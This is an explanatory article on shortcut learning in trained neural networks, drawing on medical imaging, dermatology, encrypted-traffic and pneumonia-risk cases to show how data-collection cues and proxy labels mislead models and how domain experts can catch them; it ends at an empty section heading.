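# Errors in trained neural networks that domain knowledge can catch

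## How a network can score well for the wrong reason

A neural network is a computer program that learns to make predictions from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Hospitals use neural networks to look for disease in X-rays, and biologists use them to sort photographs of specimens. A network can pass its developers' tests and still base its predictions on something irrelevant, such as the make of the X-ray machine. Domain experts, who know the subject the network is used for, can often spot this kind of error even if they know little about neural networks. They might be radiologists, entomologists or structural engineers.

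### Training, labels and the held-out test

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A chest X-ray, for example, enters as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum and repeats these steps through several layers. The final output is one number, say 0.83, which developers read as a score for disease. The weights are random before training, so at that stage the score is unrelated to whether the patient has the disease.

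Training requires examples with known answers, called labels. Here each label is "disease" or "no disease", and it might come from a radiologist's report or a laboratory test. The training program compares the network's score with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Training can produce any arithmetic that brings the scores closer to the labels, whether or not that arithmetic has anything to do with lungs. Afterwards the developers can print out every weight, but there may be millions. The network is called a black-box model because people can see its predictions but can't directly see why it makes them, even with the full list of weights.

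With so many weights, a network could simply memorise its training examples. Developers check for this with a held-out test. They shuffle the collection, set part of it aside (often a fifth), train the network on the rest and then score it on the part set aside. A network that has only memorised will do badly. But the shuffle makes the two parts statistically alike, so a network can score well by finding any pattern that runs through the whole collection.

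### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a wide range of failures under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, so it can fail elsewhere.

Researchers trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

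At least three rules would have passed the held-out test here: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The rules agree on pictures from the original collection, so testing on more such pictures can't separate them. That requires a picture on which they disagree, such as a star in a corner where moons usually appeared or an unusually large moon. *Shortcuts*, a 2020 article by Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis in The Gradient, argues that position and shape were both valid solutions to the problem the network faced, so nothing in the problem justified people's expectation that it would settle on shape.

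The same thing happens with text. In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection in three languages, text length served as a shortcut. The usual split of 80% training and 20% test examples could not reveal this, because the link between length and label was equally strong in both parts. In *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) list taking training and test data from the same source among the reasons the problem goes unnoticed, six years after Geirhos and colleagues described the problem.

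Geirhos and colleagues partly explain why training so often ends at a shortcut when a better rule was available. The most common measure of error tends to make training stop improving once the network has found one simple predictor, and the usual method of adjusting weights also favours simple functions. More data rarely fixes this. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the photographs, adding a million more taken in the same way leaves grass as good a predictor of "cow" as before.

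Researchers knew the problem by older names, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reported that 89% of the horse's answers were right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. He traced the difference to a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head at the correct tap.

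### Two hospitals

An invented example shows how large the effect on a score can be. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. Of these, 400 (40%) from A and 40 (4%) from B come from patients with the disease. Suppose a network has learned only to recognise which hospital an X-ray comes from, perhaps by a metal marker that one hospital lays on the patient. (Real networks have done nearly this with pneumonia.) It gives every X-ray from A a high score and every X-ray from B a low one.

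Such a model is often measured by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The collection holds 440 diseased and 1,560 healthy patients, which makes 440 × 1,560 = 686,400 possible pairs. They fall into four groups:

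| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Number of pairs | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 400 × 960 = 384,000 | right |
| A | A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | tie |
| B | B | 40 × 960 = 38,400 | tie |
| B | A | 40 × 600 = 24,000 | wrong |

The 278,400 tied pairs each count as half, so the AUC is (384,000 + 139,200) ÷ 686,400, or about 0.76. Within hospital A or hospital B alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

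Testing on held-out films doesn't reveal the problem. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the films, they get about 200 from each hospital, with roughly 80 diseased patients from A and 8 from B. These proportions are the same as in the full set, so the AUC is again about 0.76.

A second network might base its scores on the lungs, with moderate skill, and score patients the same way at both hospitals. If it ranks 76% of pairs correctly wherever the patients come from, it ties with the first network on the held-out test. A subgroup test, which computes the score separately for each part of the data, tells the two apart. The lung-based network gets 0.76 in each hospital, while the network that recognises the hospital gets 0.5.

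That difference matters even if neither hospital ever changes. A doctor at hospital A wants to know which of her patients are ill, but the hospital-recognising network gives them all the same score. The network can do even worse if circumstances change. Suppose the specialist clinic moves, so that 4% of A's patients and 40% of B's now have the disease. The same network would then score about 0.24, well below guessing.

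An external test uses data from another site, period or population. At a third hospital with no marker that the network recognises, every film might get the same score, and the AUC would drop to 0.5. But an external test only exposes a shortcut if the cue is no longer connected with the answer in the new data. Two new hospitals with the same markers and the same imbalance of patients would produce an AUC of 0.76 again. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes this loss of connection in its formal definition, which divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and during use it carries none. Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part.

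The hospital in this example is a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the label that makes an irrelevant feature look predictive. Hospital A puts its marker on the film and also treats more of the sick patients, so a network can use the marker as a shortcut to predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that machine-learning papers often use "confounder" for the shortcut itself. The distinction matters partly because some shortcuts arise without any confounder in the causal sense, so dealing with every known confounder may still leave a shortcut in place.

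### The story of the army's tanks

Many introductions to this subject include a story about an army that trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed its held-out test but failed on new pictures. Somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

There is no good evidence that the tank story is true. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected decades of retellings and found no primary source for any of them. The versions disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the tanks were photographed under clouds or in sun. Branwen's best guess is that the story began with a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, recalled half a century later that he had suggested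 the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Branwen thinks the talk may have been about a published tank-recognition project from those years. That project reported no such failure, and its researchers had already considered how to correct for brightness.

Branwen quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but an attribution map, which shows the parts of the input that most affected the prediction, revealed that its predictions depended on the bubbles rather than the insects.

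Branwen also thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger, which is partly right. When researchers test an image classifier on a different collection, its accuracy usually falls but doesn't collapse. In a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, which used an older kind of model, accuracy at recognising cars went from 57% to 36% between two collections. Such a model had learned something about both cars and its own collection. Real networks probably tend to fall between the two invented ones above, which makes them harder to judge because only part of the score is sound and the total doesn't show how much.

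### What a domain expert adds

A test score comes entirely from the collection of examples. A domain expert knows things that the collection leaves out.

Some domain knowledge is about how the data arose. A radiographer at hospital A knows about the metal marker and why the sickest patients end up there. The students who photographed the insects knew that they had worked box by box, though nobody may have thought to ask them. An expert also knows which causes are possible. A marker on a patient's shoulder cannot cause pneumonia, however well it predicts the label. Experts also know what their field has already established, so doctors could object to a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients.

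A radiologist can reject a rule that depends on a metal marker without being able to state the correct rule in full. Geirhos and colleagues note that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder" and that for complex problems people mostly can't write it down, which is why they train a network. In medicine, the network may also be meant to outperform people, so a cue that surprises the expert could be a discovery. The surprise is a good reason to investigate, and sometimes the investigation will show that the expert was wrong.

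Experts find three different faults, and it helps to keep them apart because they need different tests and different repairs.

A network relies on a wrong cue when it uses something irrelevant, such as the hospital marker or the bubbles, to predict labels that record the right thing. Subgroup and external tests can expose this, and better-collected data can often fix it. Dietterich concluded that researchers should randomise the order of the photographs even when they don't know what might go wrong.

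When a network is trained on the wrong target, the fault is in the label. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and trains a network to predict how much each patient will cost. Cost is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest. The network may predict cost extremely well, from sensible medical evidence, at every hospital in the country. It will also do well on an external test that uses the same label, so the problem will be visible only to someone who asks what the label measures. Branwen considers a wrong objective more dangerous than biased data because no amount of representative data can fix it and a more capable system optimizes it more effectively. That seems right here, since a more accurate network would only reproduce the hospital's spending more closely.

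A network can have high average accuracy and still give impossible answers, which contradict something that must be true. If it gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving one year and an 80% chance of surviving two, at least one of the figures is wrong, since everyone who survives two years has survived one. A doctor can reject this pair of predictions without waiting to learn what happens to the patient or knowing which cue the network used.

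## Cues left by the way the data was collected

### Which hospital took the X-ray

The example of hospitals A and B resembles a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana for external tests. In the Mount Sinai collection, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH's and 1.0% in Indiana's.

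One network was trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each training hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, so the drop in Indiana probably doesn't mean that the network reads lungs worse in a new place. As with hospitals A and B, much of the 0.931 came from pairs of X-rays that the network could rank just by recognising the hospital.

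After outside review, the researchers added a baseline that ignored the images and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC was 0.861, compared with the network's 0.931. A reader who saw only the network's AUC would hardly guess that this baseline came so close.

Zech and colleagues trained another network only to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it misclassified just 12 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Attribution maps highlighted the corners of the image, where radiographers place a metal token to show which side is left or right. But the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners, image processing or file compression could leave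 traces of the hospital across the whole image.

This shows that the X-rays contain the information, but a pneumonia network might still ignore it. To find out, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays | AUC in Indiana |
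|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on held-out X-rays as the hospitals became more unequal, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. The held-out figures are much more precise, and hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a cue.

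Doctors at Mount Sinai could have predicted the imbalance. Most of the hospital's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labels differed too. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, so part of the gap between the hospitals may reflect how people wrote and processed reports.

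### Routines inside a single hospital

Training a network on one hospital's X-rays and using it only there isn't enough to avoid this problem. Zech and colleagues found that, within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

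The researchers understood the reason only after they looked through the images themselves. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with the colours inverted, so air looked white instead of black. A radiologist would see this at once in two X-rays laid side by side, but nobody on the project had made that comparison before training.

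In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied such routines more systematically. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture according to the radiologists' notes. For each X-ray, they also gathered five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen) and fourteen about how the hospital handled the case, such as which scanner was used and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

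Neural networks given only a hip X-ray could predict, with better than chance accuracy, the model of scanner (AUC 1.00), whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79) and whether the hip was broken (0.78). They were about as good at telling that a doctor had wanted the X-ray quickly as at telling that the hip was broken.

Fractures are correlated with the circumstances in which an X-ray is taken. An elderly patient who has just fallen is more likely to have a fracture than somebody with long-standing hip pain, and may also go to a different department and a different scanner. To separate the fracture from these circumstances, Badgeley and colleagues built new test sets by matching each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't but was as similar as possible in the recorded facts, so that those facts no longer predicted the label.

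The AUC was 0.77 with randomly chosen comparison X-rays, 0.76 after matching on age and sex, 0.67 after matching on all five patient facts, and 0.52 after also matching on how the hospital handled the case. The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so it is indistinguishable from guessing. A separate model that used only the facts about the hospital's handling, without the X-rays, reached 0.89.

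This detector was weak by design, so it doesn't show that fracture detectors in general work this way. The researchers wanted to compare many models quickly, so they took a network already trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output for each X-ray to ten numbers, and fitted a simple formula to those. The ten numbers captured the biggest differences between the images, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. The method also shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may be too coarse to show a fine crack, and the training data contained only 572 X-rays with fractures.

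A detector that Gale and colleagues built in Adelaide, Australia, kept its AUC of 0.99 in the same matching test. It first cropped the image to the hip joint, then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and it was trained on many more fractures. This result is encouraging, but the test was easier to pass because the Adelaide data included fewer variables to match on.

A network's hidden use of the patient's circumstances can mislead a radiologist even when it makes the score more accurate. A radiologist who sees a high score for a patient who has just fallen may treat the score and the fall as separate reasons to suspect a fracture. If the network has already picked up signs of the fall, the radiologist counts the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient facts as if they were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for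 a model trained on both together, a small but statistically significant loss.

### Collections joined from separate sources

The two-hospital problem is worst when every positive example comes from one source and every negative example from another, because anything that differs between the sources then predicts the label perfectly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks on collections like this because X-rays of infected patients were scarce.

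DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in Nature Machine Intelligence, 2021), rebuilt such a network to see what it had learned. Their positive examples were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and their negative examples came from an NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. They also assembled a second dataset that looked safer because its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region, Valencia in Spain, and were published by the same research team. Training involves some randomness, so they varied the network slightly and audited hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

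The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the first dataset but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish one. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out Spanish X-rays and badly on the first dataset. The Spanish sources were less alike than they seemed, because the negative X-rays came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets dated from different periods.

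A fall like this could also occur without a shortcut if authors choose especially clear cases for their figures, because the Spanish X-rays might then be harder. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, as it did when they replaced the network with simpler models.

They then looked for the cues using attribution maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image, and arrows that appeared only in the X-rays taken from articles and websites. The researchers also trained a pair of image-generating networks. One redrew negative X-rays to look as if they came from the positive source, and the other did the reverse. The lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but the markers and the shading along the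 borders also changed. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn images the opposite diagnosis from the originals.

The redrawn images changed in several ways at once, so they couldn't show how much any one cue mattered. The researchers therefore took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped only the markers. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 randomly placed patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative X-ray's score more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the positive one's more. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in images from the positive source, raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single images, so the exact sizes don't mean much, but a marker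 shouldn't have an effect this large on any image.

A radiologist could have foreseen the arrows. Authors add them to figures to show readers where the disease is, so an arrow in an X-ray from an article is almost as informative as the label. Medical knowledge may also have helped the people who assembled other collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a search for two cues, image sharpness and contrast. Both revealed the label in COVIDx, a collection from the computer science community, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. The Valencia result is a reason for caution, because a collection without those two cues can still contain others.

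DeGrave and colleagues also found cues that their external test could have missed. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, and either cue might be linked to COVID-19 in both. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That seems a fair inference, since half of the performance was lost on the external data and some of the rest probably came from shared cues, but they didn't directly measure how much those cues contributed.

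The same worry applies to any cue that comes from standard medical practice. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn that portable X-rays are more likely to show pneumonia, or that patients with a chest drain have a collapsed lung. Such rules might hold at nearly every hospital and still be of little use to a doctor.

### Ink and rulers on the skin

The arrows in the COVID-19 data were added after the pictures had been taken, but in dermatology the equivalent mark is often on the patient. Surgeons draw around a mole in purple ink, called gentian violet, before they cut it out. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) studied how this ink affects a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network was already on the European market as an approved medical device. The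 study used three sets of close-up images, with 130 moles or melanomas in each.

Ink markings on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores, including those of harmless moles. As a result, the share of harmless moles that it correctly classified (its specificity) fell significantly. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the markings "significantly interfered" with correct diagnosis of moles.

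The likely explanation is that doctors draw on the moles that worry them. If many of the inked moles in the training images were melanomas, ink would predict melanoma. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study whose images also included surgical markings, raises the similar possibility that doctors outline the more suspicious lesions. Because Winkler and colleagues tested a finished product, their experiment shows that the ink changed the scores, but how the network learned the cue is an inference. Any dermatologist could have made that inference in advance, since they routinely see such markings.

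Winkler's group later tested scale bars, the small rulers that appear in many skin images. Physician's Weekly gives the results. The most disruptive scale bar reduced the network's AUC from 0.953 to 0.520, barely better than guessing. Four of the bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network classified every harmless mole as a melanoma. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas that it caught, stayed between 87% and 95.7%, so a clinic that checked only for missed cancers would not have noticed the problem.

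### Beer, beans and what happens when a cue is blocked

Developers often can't fix the problem by removing each of these cues, for example by cropping out the metal token, erasing the arrows or asking surgeons to use their pens only after the photograph. A deliberately absurd experiment suggests why.

In a 2024 study in Scientific Reports, Hill, Koback and Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an NIH research programme, and the networks predicted both habits more accurately than chance. The researchers traced the predictions to irrelevant differences, such as the model and location of the X-ray machine, rather than to any "hidden truth about beans or beer" in the knees. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink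 beer* describes the study.

Geography could explain how a network predicts from an image of a knee whether someone eats refried beans. If people in one region eat them more often than people elsewhere, and the clinic there has its own type of imaging machine, a network that recognises the machine can predict the diet. Predictions of beer drinking might rest partly on real anatomy, because men drink more beer on average and tend to have larger knees, but beer does not cause that difference in size.

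The experiment is useful because people can reject the claim about beans without medical training. If the researchers had used the same X-rays to predict something plausible, such as which patients would have worse pain in five years, cues from the machine and the clinic might have produced a similar score, and a surgeon would have had much less reason to doubt it. Developers can run the same kind of test by training a network on a label that the picture cannot possibly show. If the network succeeds, the data contains other cues to the label.

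The Dartmouth researchers were only "marginally successful" when they tried to remove the biases. The networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken, and Hill said that a network kept from learning one of these things would learn another it had previously ignored. This is expected, because training tends to settle on the easiest predictor still available. At Mount Sinai and the NIH, cropping out the metal token would have removed one sign of the hospital but left dozens of image regions that each identified it.

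The token, the compression and the contrast all help the network predict pneumonia because one hospital had far more of it than the other. If both hospitals have the same pneumonia rate, these cues no longer help. Zech and colleagues set both rates to 5% in one of their five sets, and it was the only set in which the network scored about the same on held-out X-rays (0.739) as on X-rays from Indiana (0.732).

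However, balancing requires discarding data from sites that have too many or too few cases, and it works only for factors that somebody has recorded. Developers can also easily balance the wrong factors. In the hip study, matching patients by age and sex barely changed the score, and a developer who had stopped there would have declared the detector sound. Someone who knows how patients move through the hospital is more likely to identify which other factors to include.

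### Shared models and encrypted traffic in 2026

Many medical developers now start with a foundation model, a large network that another group has trained on a huge number of images. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the developers train a small model on the embeddings. If the embeddings contain information about which hospital an image came from, every tool built on that foundation model can use it as a cue.

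Pathology models, which analyse microscope images of tissue, are likely to encounter such cues because laboratories differ in how they stain and scan their slides. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that these models can rely on where a slide came from. A direct check would be to train a simple classifier to identify the medical centre from the embedding. Even if the classifier succeeded, further tests would be needed to show that a diagnostic tool used that information, as Zech and colleagues had to do with their five sets of patients.

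Cajas and colleagues looked for traces of patients' sex, age and race in embeddings of chest X-rays. They applied thirteen detection methods to seven networks on one collection and four on another. On the first collection, six to eight methods flagged sex, depending on the network, but three of the thirteen also flagged artificial data that contained no signal. Without those three, the count was three to five out of ten on the first collection and two or three out of ten on the second. The embeddings therefore seem to contain traces of sex, which is unsurprising for images of the chest, but the methods' results differ considerably.

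The same fault occurs outside medicine. Network operators use classifiers to identify which app or malicious software produced a stream of encrypted internet traffic. The contents are unreadable, so the classifier has to rely on timing and on each packet's header, which contains details such as the sender's address. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, examined 19 public collections of this traffic for shortcuts.

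Before anyone trains a classifier, their method scores each header field from 0 to 1 for how much the field reveals about the label, after correcting for coincidence. A person who understands network protocols then checks whether the connection makes sense for the highest-scoring fields. Internet addresses and port numbers scored near the top in all three tasks they studied. A network engineer would immediately be suspicious, because an address identifies a machine and can change when the machine moves to another network. Some collections had the link built in because their creators had used the addresses to assign the labels.

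An engineer would also distrust the "window size", a field that states how much data a device is ready to receive. Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that kept losing packets. The distribution of window sizes changed drastically between the two, while that of packet lengths barely changed. A classifier that relied on window size could recognise the quality of the connection instead of the app.

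To see how much classifiers depended on such fields, the researchers hid them in six collections and measured accuracy again. On a collection of ordinary and VPN traffic, the accuracy of NetMamba, a recent neural network, fell from 88.5% to 83.1% when the addresses and ports were set to zero, and to 78.2% when they were replaced with random ones. On ransomware, its accuracy fell from 39.1% to 28.7% with zeros and to 25.5% with random values. Accuracy dropped on all six collections, though on some by less than two percentage points.

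NetMamba improved slightly on three of the six collections when Wang and colleagues set the server's name, another header field, to zero. These figures don't support their claim that removing the name consistently lowered accuracy. All of these tests used the original recordings with some fields hidden, so they don't show how far accuracy would fall on a new network.

Wang and colleagues don't recommend deleting every suspicious field. An address may be a good cue in a factory where the machines never move. A server's name can be good evidence of which app is running, but it is a fragile cue for malware, which can change the name to avoid detection.

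## Labels that record what people did

A radiologist can immediately reject a metal marker as a cue for pneumonia, but some errors are harder to recognise because the pattern is real and involves a medical fact, and the fault is in the label. Between a patient's arrival and the recorded outcome, doctors order tests, give treatment and spend money, all of which affect the outcome. A network can therefore predict that outcome very well and still mislead a doctor who wants to know what would happen if she acted differently.

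### The pneumonia project of the 1990s

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. They planned to estimate each patient's chance of dying, admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous, especially for people with weak immune systems.

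Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results. On a second dataset the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the records because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

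Nobody saw this rule in the neural networks, and Caruana and colleagues report no direct test for it. They infer that the networks had "certainly" learned it because the rule-based program had. That is very likely, since logistic regression also learned that asthma lowered the risk, and a more flexible model is unlikely to miss a pattern that two simpler ones found.

The researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, whose asthma error they could correct by changing one weight. They also knew how to correct that error in the networks, but they worried about similar patterns that they couldn't see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. However, logistic regression was less accurate. On the first dataset,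 it put about 23 in every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with only 14 for the networks.

### Right about the records, wrong about admission

An accurate model can give dangerous advice, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma. Of the asthmatics, 20% would die if untreated and 5% die in intensive care, so the hospital sends them all to intensive care. Of the other 900 patients, 10% die whether or not they are in intensive care. The records therefore show 5 deaths among the asthmatics and 90 among the others.

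A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else. Both figures exactly match the recorded death rates. The hospital then uses the model to choose which patients can stay at home, starting with those at the lowest predicted risk. It sends home the 100 asthmatics, and 20 of them die instead of 5.

The tests that exposed the hospital-recognising network don't catch this error. The predictions pass a subgroup test because 5% of the asthmatics did die, and they pass an external test if doctors at the other hospital also send asthmatics to intensive care.

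The dangerous model even has the higher AUC. There are 95 × 905 = 85,975 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The model ranks 90 × 95 = 8,550 of them correctly and 5 × 810 = 4,050 incorrectly, and the rest are ties, so its AUC is about 0.53. A doctor deciding on admission would want a model that gave asthmatics the higher score, but that model's AUC would be about 0.47.

The data don't include what happens to asthmatics who go home. To find out directly, researchers would have to withhold intensive care from randomly chosen asthmatics, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff never miss a dose, researchers can't learn what the risk would be without the aspirin from that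 hospital's records, however many there are.

Another explanation for the asthma pattern, from the same interview, is that people with asthma seek care as soon as they notice symptoms. If intensive care accounts for the low death rate, sending asthmatics home removes the protection. But if they also tend to arrive earlier in the illness, some of their advantage is real when the doctor first sees them and might last wherever they are treated. Both explanations may well be true, so a doctor who knows that the pattern is misleading still doesn't know the correct risk.

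### A model that doctors can read

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second of the old datasets with a type of model that doctors can inspect piece by piece. The data covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, and recorded 46 facts about each. The model, called a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, has this form:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

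Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so E[y] is the predicted chance of death. Each xⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and fⱼ is a curve that converts it into risk points. The last sum adds points for pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The starting value b₀ represents the average patient.

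The function g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so that points can be added. A 10% risk corresponds to log odds of −2.2. If asthma contributes −0.2 points, the total becomes −2.4, or a risk of about 8.3%.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The additive model's curves can bend. The researchers built them from many small decision trees, so the model isn't a neural network. A doctor can read each curve as a graph and see exactly how many points the model gives for any value.

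On held-out patients, the additive model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Much of this small gain probably came from using exact measurements. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided measurements into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. But the old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable additive model seems roughly as accurate as they were.

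The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommend further investigation before anyone edits the curves.

Other curves reflected how people had filled in the records. Most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that is normally between 10 and 20. The zero meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. A network could use that zero as a sign of the doctor's first impression. The prediction might be accurate, but it would be of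 little use to the doctor whose impression it repeats, and it would change if the hospital began testing everyone.

The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered every rate in that range as 0. The model's curve between 40 and 120 is therefore not based on any recorded rates. If a hospital connected the model to a monitor that reported a healthy rate of 75, the score would come from this part of the curve. A nurse could have explained the zeros, but only after someone noticed the odd curve and asked about it.

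The risk curve for age also jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might come from retirement, which can change a person's activity and insurance. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it. If so, the jump reflects how doctors treat these patients more than the patients' physical condition. It could also be an accident of the sample, since the estimates are less certain at that age. The researchers propose training on other samples to see whether it persists.

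This kind of reading depends on separate, named facts, so it suits a table of ages and blood tests much better than an X-ray, where no single pixel has a medical meaning. Developers of image networks usually use attribution maps instead.

### Editing the curves

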